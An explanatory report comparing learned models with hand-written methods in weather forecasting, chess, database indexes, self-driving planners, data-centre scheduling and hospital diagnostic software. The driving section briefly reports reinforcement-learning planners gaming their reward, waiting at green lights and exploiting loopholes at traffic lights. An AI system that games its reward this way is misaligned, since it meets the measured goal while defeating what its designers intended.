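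Biegert and colleagues tried to compare single-value forecasts fairly. For each model, they used the 2020 data to convert every forecast into probabilities, requiring only that a higher forecast never mean lower expected values. A model that never forecasts above 36°C can still be informative if a forecast of 36°C reliably means a high chance of extreme heat. They then scored only the part of each converted forecast beyond an extreme threshold, on all days. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed when the threshold was a record. Because they fitted the conversion on the same data they scored, the results show how much information the forecasts contain, and a forecaster working in real time might extract less of it.

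### Two tests with ensembles

Ensembles avoid the problem because each gives a probability that a record will be broken. In October 2026, two studies compared these probabilities from learned ensembles and the IFS ensemble, using forecasts for 2022.

Wessel and colleagues studied forecasts of heat over land up to five days ahead. They included WeatherNext 2, GenCast, the raw IFS ensemble, and an IFS ensemble corrected with a statistical formula much like the one used for wind. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not).

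| Ensemble | Improvement over raw IFS in CRPS, three days ahead | Improvement in Brier score for heat records | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS | – | – | 39–45% |
| Corrected IFS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The last column gives the range over all forecast times. The raw IFS ensemble gave no warning of about four records in ten. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its record, every IFS member forecast too low a temperature even 12 hours ahead, while GenCast gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed. The statistical correction removed most of these complete misses and achieved over half of WeatherNext 2's overall gain, although it then forecast records too often. Much of the physics model's weakness on heat was therefore a systematic error in its output, as with AIFS's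 wind forecasts.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, up to ten days ahead. They used a coarser grid and covered cold and wind as well as heat. They scored the part of each forecast beyond the local record, on all days, so false alarms counted too. Two days ahead, all four beat IFS by 18 to 34% on heat and by 34 to 41% on cold. At ten days, the margins were 2 to 10% on heat and 9 to 17% on cold. On wind, three of the four were 16 to 19% better than IFS at two days, while the small GenCast was 29% worse. At longer ranges, the advantage on wind shrank for winds far above the record, and some models did worse than IFS.

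For heat, the lead grew as the threshold moved further beyond the record, whereas it would have shrunk if performance had collapsed in unfamiliar conditions. But only 28 cases were hotter than the record by two local standard deviations, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. Even with the threshold at the record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from occasions when no record fell and it had given a lower probability to one. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, but it doesn't show that a model is better at predicting the heatwaves that did happen. For the most extreme cold, by contrast, all four models did better on the events themselves.

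### Which record of the weather counts as true

Both studies found that the ranking can depend on which dataset stands in for the real weather. When Wessel and colleagues switched from ECMWF's operational analyses to ERA5, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast lost most of their lead, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records at one forecast time. ERA5 contained about 623,000 record cases in 2022 and the operational analyses about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. Developers had adjusted the two learned models to the operational analyses, and an older GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the reverse pattern. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same dependence in ordinary temperature forecasts. Against the operational analyses, WeatherNext 2 beat IFS, while the three models trained only on ERA5 lost badly.

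A learned model evidently picks up the quirks of its training dataset, and then scores well when tested against the same dataset. Weather stations are a more neutral test, although both datasets draw on their readings. Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of heat records against 5,778 stations. WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities than IFS by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast beat IFS by 7% and 16%. These leads are smaller than those in the table but still clear. The learned ensembles completely missed 50 to 52% of the records at the stations, and the raw IFS ensemble missed 62 to 63%.

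These studies make it unlikely that learned models generally fail on record heat. Both cover a single year, and ECMWF has since raised the resolution of its ensemble. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for rarer events such as extreme rain, which have few cases in a year.

The earlier criticism holds up best for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020. For heat and cold records, the learned models beat the physics forecast when scored against ERA5 and lost to it when scored against the operational analyses. For record winds, the physics forecast had the smaller error on both datasets, although choosing only record days favours it. In their September talk *Forecasting extremes*, Gascón, Haiden and Vannière (2026) still treated the question as open. They were comparing AIFS with an experimental IFS with 4.4 km grid boxes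 to find out whether fine resolution and explicit physics matter more for severe wind, rain and temperature than the learned model's better average skill.

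## Hand-written software components replaced by learned ones

ECMWF's two forecasting systems differ in several ways, including the size of their grid boxes, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from learning. Software can allow a cleaner comparison. In many programs, a developer can replace one hand-written part with a learned one and leave the rest alone, so any change in performance comes from that part. The learned part is often still at a disadvantage, because people have spent years adjusting the rest of the program to the old one.

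### Position scoring in chess

Stockfish, a free chess program, has two main parts: a search that tries out sequences of moves, and an evaluation that estimates how good the resulting positions are as a number. The search uses a method called alpha-beta, which skips lines that cannot affect the decision. If one move guarantees a score of 0.5, and the opponent can answer a second move in a way that leaves only 0.2, the program drops the second move without checking the opponent's other replies.

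Until 2020 Stockfish's evaluation combined chess concepts that experts had written as code, such as pawn structure and king safety. Volunteers tuned this code with Fishtest, which plays thousands of games between two versions of the program. In August 2020 the developers added a neural network as an alternative, using a technique first developed for shogi (Japanese chess). Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two matches between the old and new evaluations, with the same search and thinking time.

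| Time per side | Processor threads | Network won | Network lost | Drawn | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 |

Elo points are the usual measure of strength in chess. If s is a player's share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win, then

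lead = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

In the first match the score s was 0.6304, which corresponds to a difference of 92.8 Elo points. The old code was a strong baseline because volunteers had been tuning it on the same test system.

With the network, Stockfish examined about half as many positions per second, Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. It still won because it evaluated each position more accurately.

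Even half speed is fast for a network with more than 10 million weights. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", and the saving comes from its first layer. The inputs are about 41,000 yes-or-no facts, each combining the square of a king with the type and square of another piece. At most 30 are true at once for each king, and each unit in the first layer adds up the weights of the true ones. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, one fact stops being true and another becomes true, so for each unit the program computes

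new sum = old sum − weight for "knight on g1" + weight for "knight on f3"

Updating the sums after an ordinary move takes two operations instead of up to 30, and a capture takes three. When a king moves, the program must rebuild the sums for that king. The later layers have only 32, 32 and 1 units, so they are small enough to recompute for every position.

The developers trained the network on millions of positions, each evaluated by a search of moderate depth, so it learned to estimate the result of searching several moves ahead without running the search. Those searches presumably used the old scoring code at first, so the network's skill probably comes partly from the experts whose work it replaced.

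The old code lasted three more years. Later in August 2020, the developers made the program use the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material, and the faster old code otherwise. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, this gained about 20 Elo points. By 2023 the gain from keeping the old code had shrunk to about 2 points in three tests of 100,000 games each, and the developers deleted it, removing roughly a quarter of the program. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* adds that they had hoped to use it for new inputs to the network or the search, but never did. Lichess' *SF wiki exploration* puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo points behind by then, which corresponds to the newer version taking 81% of the points. Part of that gap exists because the developers had stopped improving the old code, so the 2020 matches are the fairer comparison. The program still uses alpha-beta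 search.

### Database indexes

A database uses an index to find a record from its key, such as a customer number. The standard index is the B-tree, a hierarchy of blocks that each hold a sorted list of keys and pointers to smaller ranges. With 100 pointers per block, the database can reach any of a million records in three steps. The B-tree relies only on the order of the keys, so it works about equally well whatever their values.

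Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) argued in *The Case for Learned Index Structures* that a B-tree is really a model that maps a key to a position in a sorted list, and that a learned model could take its place. If customer numbers run from 1 to 1,000,000 with none missing, customer 503,200 is at position 503,200 and no tree is necessary. Real keys have gaps and clusters, so a learned index fits the curve

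position ≈ (number of records) × (share of keys at or below this key)

One model rarely fits the whole curve well enough, so Kraska and colleagues arranged models in layers. The top model selects a lower one, and the model in the bottom layer, which can be as simple as a straight line, predicts the position.

The prediction is usually a little off, so the index also stores an error bound. While building the index, the program runs every key through the models and records the largest miss. If that miss is 63 places, the record must be in one of 127 positions, and a binary search, which halves the range at each step, finds it in at most seven steps. Searching the whole list of a million this way would take up to 20. The final hand-written search makes the answer exact. Overfitting does no harm here, because the index is used on the same keys it was trained on.

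Any correct index returns the same record, so a learned one can be better only in speed or memory. According to *ALEX* (2019), the original design looked up keys up to three times as fast as a B+tree, a common variant of the B-tree, and took less space because each model needs only two or four stored numbers. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) compared three learned indexes with several well-tuned conventional ones on four real datasets. The learned ones could be faster when the data fitted in memory, lay in one dense sorted list and never changed. Kraska was one of the researchers, so the benchmark isn't independent, but two developers of a leading conventional index also took part.

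The original learned index allowed no insertions, updates or deletions, which is a serious limitation. Adding a key in the middle of a dense list of a million records means moving half a million of them up by one place, which also makes their stored predictions wrong. A B-tree changes only a few blocks. *ALEX* leaves gaps in the list for new keys and refits its models as the data grow. *Updatable Learned Index with Precise Positions* (2021) attributes much of the remaining shifting to inexact predictions, and its design puts each key exactly where the model predicts. It handled workloads with many insertions up to 2.9 times as fast as *ALEX*, though this is the developers' own measurement and compares one learned index with another. The fitted curve also becomes less accurate if new keys follow a different pattern from the old ones, a form of distribution shift that hardly affects a B-tree.

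### Driving by rules and by imitation

A self-driving car's planner decides where the car should go over the next few seconds, based on the road and the other road users. nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, tests planners in 15-second simulations. Each planner gets a detailed map and the true positions of everything around it, so only the planning differs. Each run is scored from 0 to 100 on progress, distance from danger, keeping to the speed limit and comfort, and usually gets zero if the car causes a collision.

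Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, started from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than 20 years old for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the desired gap, while a and δ are constants that people choose. With a = 1 m/s², δ = 4, a speed of 10 m/s, a target of 15 m/s and a desired gap of 15 metres, the car accelerates at 0.55 m/s² when the gap is 30 metres and brakes at 0.76 m/s² when the gap is 12 metres.

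Their planner, PDM-Closed, applies the formula with five target speeds and three positions in the lane. It simulates the 15 resulting paths, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant speed and direction, and follows the one with the best score. It brakes hard if it predicts a collision within two seconds.

The learned planners trained by imitation, learning to predict what the human driver in a recording did next. Dauner and colleagues tested all the planners in two ways. An open-loop test measures how closely the planned path matches the human's, and the plan has no effect on the recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner steers the simulated car.

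| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |

Other cars reacted to the planner in these closed-loop runs. The ranking nearly reverses between the two tests. The open-loop test puts the car back on the human's path at every step, so a small error doesn't carry over to the next step. In the closed-loop test, the planner has to continue from wherever its last error left the car. In one example, PDM-Open was extrapolating its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road. Human recordings contain few examples of recovering from such positions, so a planner can learn little about recovery by imitating them.

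Adding the car's recent motion to the inputs of a simple version of PDM-Open raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but cut its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. A human driver's recent motion is a good guide to what they will do next, but a planner that relies on this input also continues its own mistakes.

The comparison favoured the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, because it chooses paths with a scoring function very similar to the benchmark's and because the surrounding cars followed IDM, the formula it is built on. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced those cars with learned ones that behave more like people. On a set of hard scenes, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while that of Diffusion Planner, which learns by imitation, rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed still led, 90.6 to 88.5.

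### Learning from consequences, and hybrids

Reinforcement learning avoids the imitation problem because the planner trains by driving in simulation and experiences the results of its own errors. However, someone has to write the reward. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found that an earlier planner had sometimes learned to wait at green lights because standing at the next red one earned a steady reward. They instead rewarded progress along the route, ended the run after a collision, and trained on 500 million simulated steps. They trained a second version of their planner for twice as long, with a reward that copied nuPlan's weighting.

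*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for most of the planners below on the same 1,118 scenes. The two scores for CaRL come from Jaeger and colleagues.

| Planner | Type | Other cars replay the recording | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.4 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
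| CaRL, tuned to nuPlan | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | – | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive* | Imitation, then rules | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | Rules and learning combined | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Purely learned planners have therefore overtaken PDM-Closed on its own benchmark, but only by a point or two. GIGAFLOW trained entirely by self-play, driving among copies of itself, and never used nuPlan's recordings. Its code is not public. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained planners in a similar way, but they fell short of GIGAFLOW on two other benchmarks, partly because they learned to exploit loopholes in the reward at traffic lights.

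Mosaic runs two driving planners, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*, side by side. A hand-written check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, a hand-written score picks the better of the remaining paths, and the car makes an emergency stop if neither path passes. Mosaic caused 40 collisions in 1,118 scenes without the check and 16 with it. Each planner on its own, with its original safety rules, caused 25. Choosing between the planners did not reduce collisions further, but it raised Mosaic's score. The winner of the M4 forecasting competition also kept a hand-written core, exponential smoothing, and put a neural network inside it.

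### Harder and unfamiliar roads

The best planners score so similarly on standard scenes that rarer situations are a better test. The interPlan benchmark has 80 scenes with obstacles such as crashed cars and construction zones. PDM-Closed scored about 41 there, FlowDrive* 44 and Mosaic 54. The planner in *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) reached 72 with an improved set of rules. Unlike PDM-Closed, it can change lanes and recomputes its route at every step. It also relaxes some traffic rules when something blocks the road. It is not purely hand-written, because its candidate paths include typical manoeuvres extracted from recordings of human drivers. Adding a planner based on a language model raised the score only to 74. Additional rules were thus enough for many scenes that had seemed to need learning.

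Studies don't always report the same interPlan score for the same planner. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports 57.25 for a new learned planner and 52.90 for Diffusion Planner, which scored about 25 in both of the other studies.

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners designed for nuPlan, whose recordings come from North America and Singapore, on 1,182 scenes from four German cities and San Francisco, many of them crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. The scores of imitation planners fell by up to 76%. The score of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, also fell considerably, mostly because it made less progress, but it had the fewest collisions. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, held up best overall.

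All these tests give the planner perfect knowledge of its surroundings. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) instead made planners rely on the perception of UniAD, a learned system that goes from camera images to a driving plan. Look replaced only UniAD's planner with each of 16 textbook methods and tested them in 436 realistic simulated scenes. Nine of the 16 beat the learned planner. The best, which searches for a drivable path around obstacles and then optimises the motion along it, scored 41.8 against the learned planner's 32.0. The average gain across all 16 was only about 1.5 points, so the result depends heavily on which method is chosen.

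The best method gained most with parked and oncoming cars. UniAD's planner hit a parked car in 31 of 80 scenes and the textbook planner hit one in 13, although both had the same information about the car's position. The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered into its path. UniAD is also several years old, and a newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same scenes.

### Rules that a model wrote

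Learning can also produce the rules. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write and improve ordinary computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. An engineer supplies instructions, a first working program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score.
2. The system picks earlier programs from its collection and asks a language model to change them.
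3. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions.
4. The best correct ones join the collection, and the cycle repeats.

The system keeps some variety in the collection so that it doesn't only make small changes to one early success. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used the system to improve programs that search for an answer, rather than to produce the answer directly.

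One product of this process helps run Google's data centres, where a system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. Borg needs a rule for scoring how well each machine suits a job. A simple rule might prefer the machine on which processor time and memory would run out together. If a job would leave one machine with 20% of each, and another with no processor time but 40% of its memory, the rule picks the first, because no job could use the leftover memory on the second. AlphaEvolve found a better scoring function than the one in use, and it is also a short, simple formula. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would be equivalent to 7,000 extra machines in a fleet of a million. The percentage is small, but engineers already had good reason to improve this rule by hand.

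This can count as a success for rules or for learning, depending on whether one looks at how the formula runs or how it was found. When Borg scores a machine, it follows an explicit formula that an engineer can read, test and correct, like a hand-written rule. But an automatic search found the form of that formula by measuring results, and by that standard it belongs with the learned models. Like them, it may do worse when the jobs change, even if it scored well on the evaluator's past workloads.

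People still supplied the starting program and, most importantly, the definition of a good result. Fishtest had worked in much the same way for Stockfish's old evaluation, except that volunteers wrote the changes. A network then beat the best code they had found. In Borg, though, a simple formula could still be improved once there was a way to try enough alternatives.

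## Field studies and trials in hospitals

Borg assigns each job in a data centre directly to the machine it scores best, but hospital software usually advises a doctor or nurse, who may already know what it reports, disagree with it, or be too busy to read it. A program can therefore be accurate on stored records without affecting patients.

Stored records can also make false alarms look rarer than they will be in use. Suppose a program flags 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). In a test collection of 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, it raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones. In an emergency department where 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 89% to 14% because far fewer of the patients are ill.

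Some hospitals compare results before and after installing a program, but staffing, treatments and the mix of patients may change over the same period. A randomised trial assigns patients at random to care with or without the program. With enough patients, the two groups differ on average only in whether their care includes the program, so the trial measures the combined effect of the program and the staff's response to it.

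### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from 12 viewpoints, called leads. Conventional software locates each wave in the trace, measures heights and intervals, and applies written thresholds. For example, if the main spike starts more than 200 milliseconds after the start of the first small wave, the program reports a conduction delay.

Doctors also use thresholds to help decide who gets emergency treatment for a blocked coronary artery. After the main spike, the ECG trace normally returns to its baseline, but a blockage can hold it higher, which doctors call ST elevation. The standard STEMI criteria require an elevation of at least 1 mm (0.1 millivolts) in two neighbouring leads. In leads V2 and V3, on the front of the chest, the minimum is 2 mm for men of 40 or over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women. An elevation of 1.8 mm in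 both V2 and V3 therefore meets the criteria for a 50-year-old woman but not for a man of the same age.

Some blockages cause little or no ST elevation. Powerful Medical trained a neural network called Queen of Hearts on more than 18,000 ECGs, using angiography (X-ray imaging of the arteries) to identify which patients had a blockage, so it could pick up any pattern in the trace that went with a blocked artery. In *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lindow, Nyström and colleagues applied the network to stored ECGs from 24,511 chest-pain patients at five Swedish emergency departments, 467 of whom had a blocked artery.

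| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEMI criteria | 23% | 98% | 17% |
| Glasgow program (conventional software) | 32% | 98% | 26% |
| Extended criteria | 41% | 95% | 14% |
| Queen of Hearts | 52% | 99% | 51% |

The extended criteria add viewpoints calculated from the same leads, plus separate rules for heart conditions that distort the trace. They caught more blockages but also raised many more false alarms. The STEMI criteria flagged 611 patients, of whom 107 had a blocked artery. Queen of Hearts flagged 480, of whom 243 had one, including all but seven of those 107. It caught a blockage in a 68-year-old woman whose ECG met neither set of criteria and whose trace the Glasgow program labelled as a usually harmless pattern. It also missed a 62-year-old man who met both sets, because it gave him a score of 0.49 and the cut-off was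 0.5.

Three of the researchers own shares in Powerful Medical, although the company ran the network without knowing which patients had blockages. The baselines may also be somewhat weak. The Glasgow program was not built specifically to find blocked arteries. It tends to measure less ST elevation than doctors do, so doctors applying the same criteria would probably have found more blockages and raised more false alarms.

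Other networks have also beaten the conventional methods. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* describes one trained on part of the same Swedish data. On held-out patients its sensitivity was 62%, compared with 27% for the STEMI criteria at the same specificity. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* covers 304 patients for whom a hospital had called out its emergency heart team. The model recognised 86 of the 118 false alarms but would have missed about 20 of the 186 patients who needed the team.

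*Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* shows how much the choice of cut-off matters. The neural network classified 83% of the test ECGs correctly, compared with 57% for a conventional program. But the conventional program was set to miss very little, with a sensitivity of 95%, while the network's was 79%. When the researchers lowered the network's cut-off until its sensitivity also reached 95%, its accuracy dropped to 52%, below the conventional program's 57%.

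None of these studies shows that patients did better. In the Swedish data, only 21 of the 243 patients whose blockage Queen of Hearts detected had angiography within 90 minutes, so there was room for faster treatment. But no doctor saw the network's output, and nobody knows how many would have acted on it. *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks* mentions one study in which a learned algorithm shortened the time to treatment, but that algorithm looked for ordinary ST-elevation heart attacks, which the written criteria are designed to catch.

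### Mammograms

Two generations of mammography software have been tested in everyday use. The older generation, computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots for the radiologist. It used a trained classifier that relied on measurements designed by people, such as the shape of a mass or the clustering of bright specks. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such product in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

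*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that American radiologists read with detection software and 129,807 that they read without it.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
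| Of these, cancers still confined to the milk ducts | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about that subgroup result. The study was not randomised, but it adjusted for differences between the women and showed no sign of a benefit in any age group or at any level of breast density.

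Laboratory tests had looked promising because they measured how often the software marked a known cancer. In practice, radiologists also had to dismiss its false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic estimate, for every 1,000 women the software would reveal one additional cancer and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists also tend to overlook a visible cancer more often when the software has not marked it.

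Neural networks, which learn their own image features, make fewer false marks. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* (Mayo, Kent and colleagues, 2019) compared an older commercial product with a network on the same 245 screening examinations. The older product made 0.92 false marks per image and the network 0.29, or about 3.7 and 1.2 per standard four-image examination. Both marked all the cancers, but there were only three, too few for a meaningful comparison of sensitivity.

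The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer system, Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as based on a convolutional neural network. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with the software. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, the software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. These radiologists could also see the software's findings.

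*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with the software and 5.0 without it. The software reduced their reading workload by 44%, and false alarms did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, which was not quite significant.

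Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed, as it had set out to, that the software did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not establish that the software lowers the rate.

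Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with the software, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain was in invasive cancers, whereas the older American software had raised detection only of cancers confined to the ducts. Radiologists using the software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would apparently not have come to light within two years. Because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, the European panel thinks they were caught early. Longer follow-up would be needed to rule out that some were harmless.

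MASAI compared software plus radiologists with two radiologists. It had no group in which radiologists used the older software, so the two generations of software can only be compared indirectly. In the United States, the older software only added marks for the radiologist to check, while in Sweden the newer software also determined which mammograms needed a second reader. England has launched a larger trial of AI-assisted screening, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)).

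### Sepsis and other warning scores

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early antibiotics can save lives. Many hospitals use scores that warn staff when a patient is getting worse. A nurse can calculate one of these, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), by hand, giving points for seven observations such as pulse and blood pressure. A patient with a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute (2 points), a pulse of 115 (2 points), a temperature of 38.5°C (1 point) and otherwise normal observations scores 5, a common threshold for an urgent review.

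Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, with five other scores on 362,926 stays at seven American hospitals. The outcome was a move to intensive care or death within 24 hours, whatever the cause. eCART, which uses gradient-boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.895, and NEWS had 0.829. The Deterioration Index, a widely used commercial score from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, did worse than NEWS, with an AUC of 0.808.

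The practical gain from eCART was fewer alarms. At matched thresholds, it would have flagged 73,761 patients and caught 13,989 deteriorations, while NEWS would have flagged 115,301 and caught 14,055. Some of the researchers are affiliated with AgileMD, which sells eCART. The study also did not compare eCART with a well-fitted regression on the same records. In reviews of clinical risk models, learned models rarely beat that baseline by much.

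Epic's first sepsis model was a regression with shrunken coefficients, and therefore a hand-specified method. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. One reason for the gap was that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already.

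Epic replaced the regression in its sepsis model with gradient-boosted trees in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same patients at four American health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits. The new model did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The trees probably account for only part of the improvement, because Epic had also corrected earlier flaws and each site had tuned the new model on its own past patients. The new model was also the one sending alerts during the study. If an alert led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, that could help a patient meet the study's definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. But sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which suggests that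 this effect was small.

Without some filtering, even the better model would be a nuisance, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

Evidence that such alerts help patients is limited. Edelson and colleagues cite studies in which deaths fell after hospitals introduced an earlier version of eCART or a similar program, but before-and-after differences can have other causes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a systematic review that found only one trial that randomised individual patients. That trial showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

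### Why accuracy changes from one hospital to the next

The first Epic model had an AUC anywhere from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The new model varies less, but it still varies:

| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC of the new model | Score that catches 60% of cases |
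|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 |
| Oregon | 44% | 0.85 | 29 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 72% | 0.90 | 37 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 60% | 0.92 | 35 |

Patients differ between hospitals. Sepsis that begins before admission seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay, and the large specialist centres in Michigan and Oregon have more of the second kind. The suitable cut-off also differs between hospitals. If Michigan had adopted Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

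Hospitals also differ in when they order tests. If one hospital measures lactate, a blood marker of sepsis, only when a doctor is worried, a model trained there can learn to treat the test itself as a warning sign. At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, having the test says nothing about a patient's risk. In Wong and colleagues' study, the model gave no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

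Distribution shift lowers accuracy but does not necessarily favour simple methods. *A Machine-Learning Approach for Dynamic Prediction of Sepsis-Induced Coagulopathy* compared methods for predicting a clotting disorder in sepsis patients, first on records like those used for training and then on separate records from across the United States.

| Method | AUC on the original data | AUC on the outside data |
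|---|---|---|
| Learned model, all variables | 0.869 | 0.842 |
| Learned model, fewer variables | 0.854 | 0.803 |
| Logistic regression | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| Points score used by doctors | 0.709 | 0.752 |

The regression lost the most accuracy, and the points score, which had not been fitted to the original data, did better on the new patients. The learned models lost some accuracy but stayed ahead. ECG software shows much the same pattern. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports that the AUC of a learned model for detecting blocked arteries fell from 0.91 to 0.87 at two outside sites, while the AUC of commercial software fell from 0.78 to 0.75.

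The share of blocked arteries that a method detects also depends on the patients tested. In an earlier international evaluation, Queen of Hearts detected about 81% of blocked arteries and the STEMI criteria about 33%, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*. In Sweden, the figures were 52% and 23%. Swedish ambulance crews take patients with an obvious ST-elevation heart attack straight to a heart unit, so the emergency departments in the study saw mostly the harder cases.

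A hospital can reduce such losses by tuning a model on its own records. All four health systems did this with Epic's tree-based model, so Wong and colleagues could not say how well it would work at a hospital that installed it unchanged.
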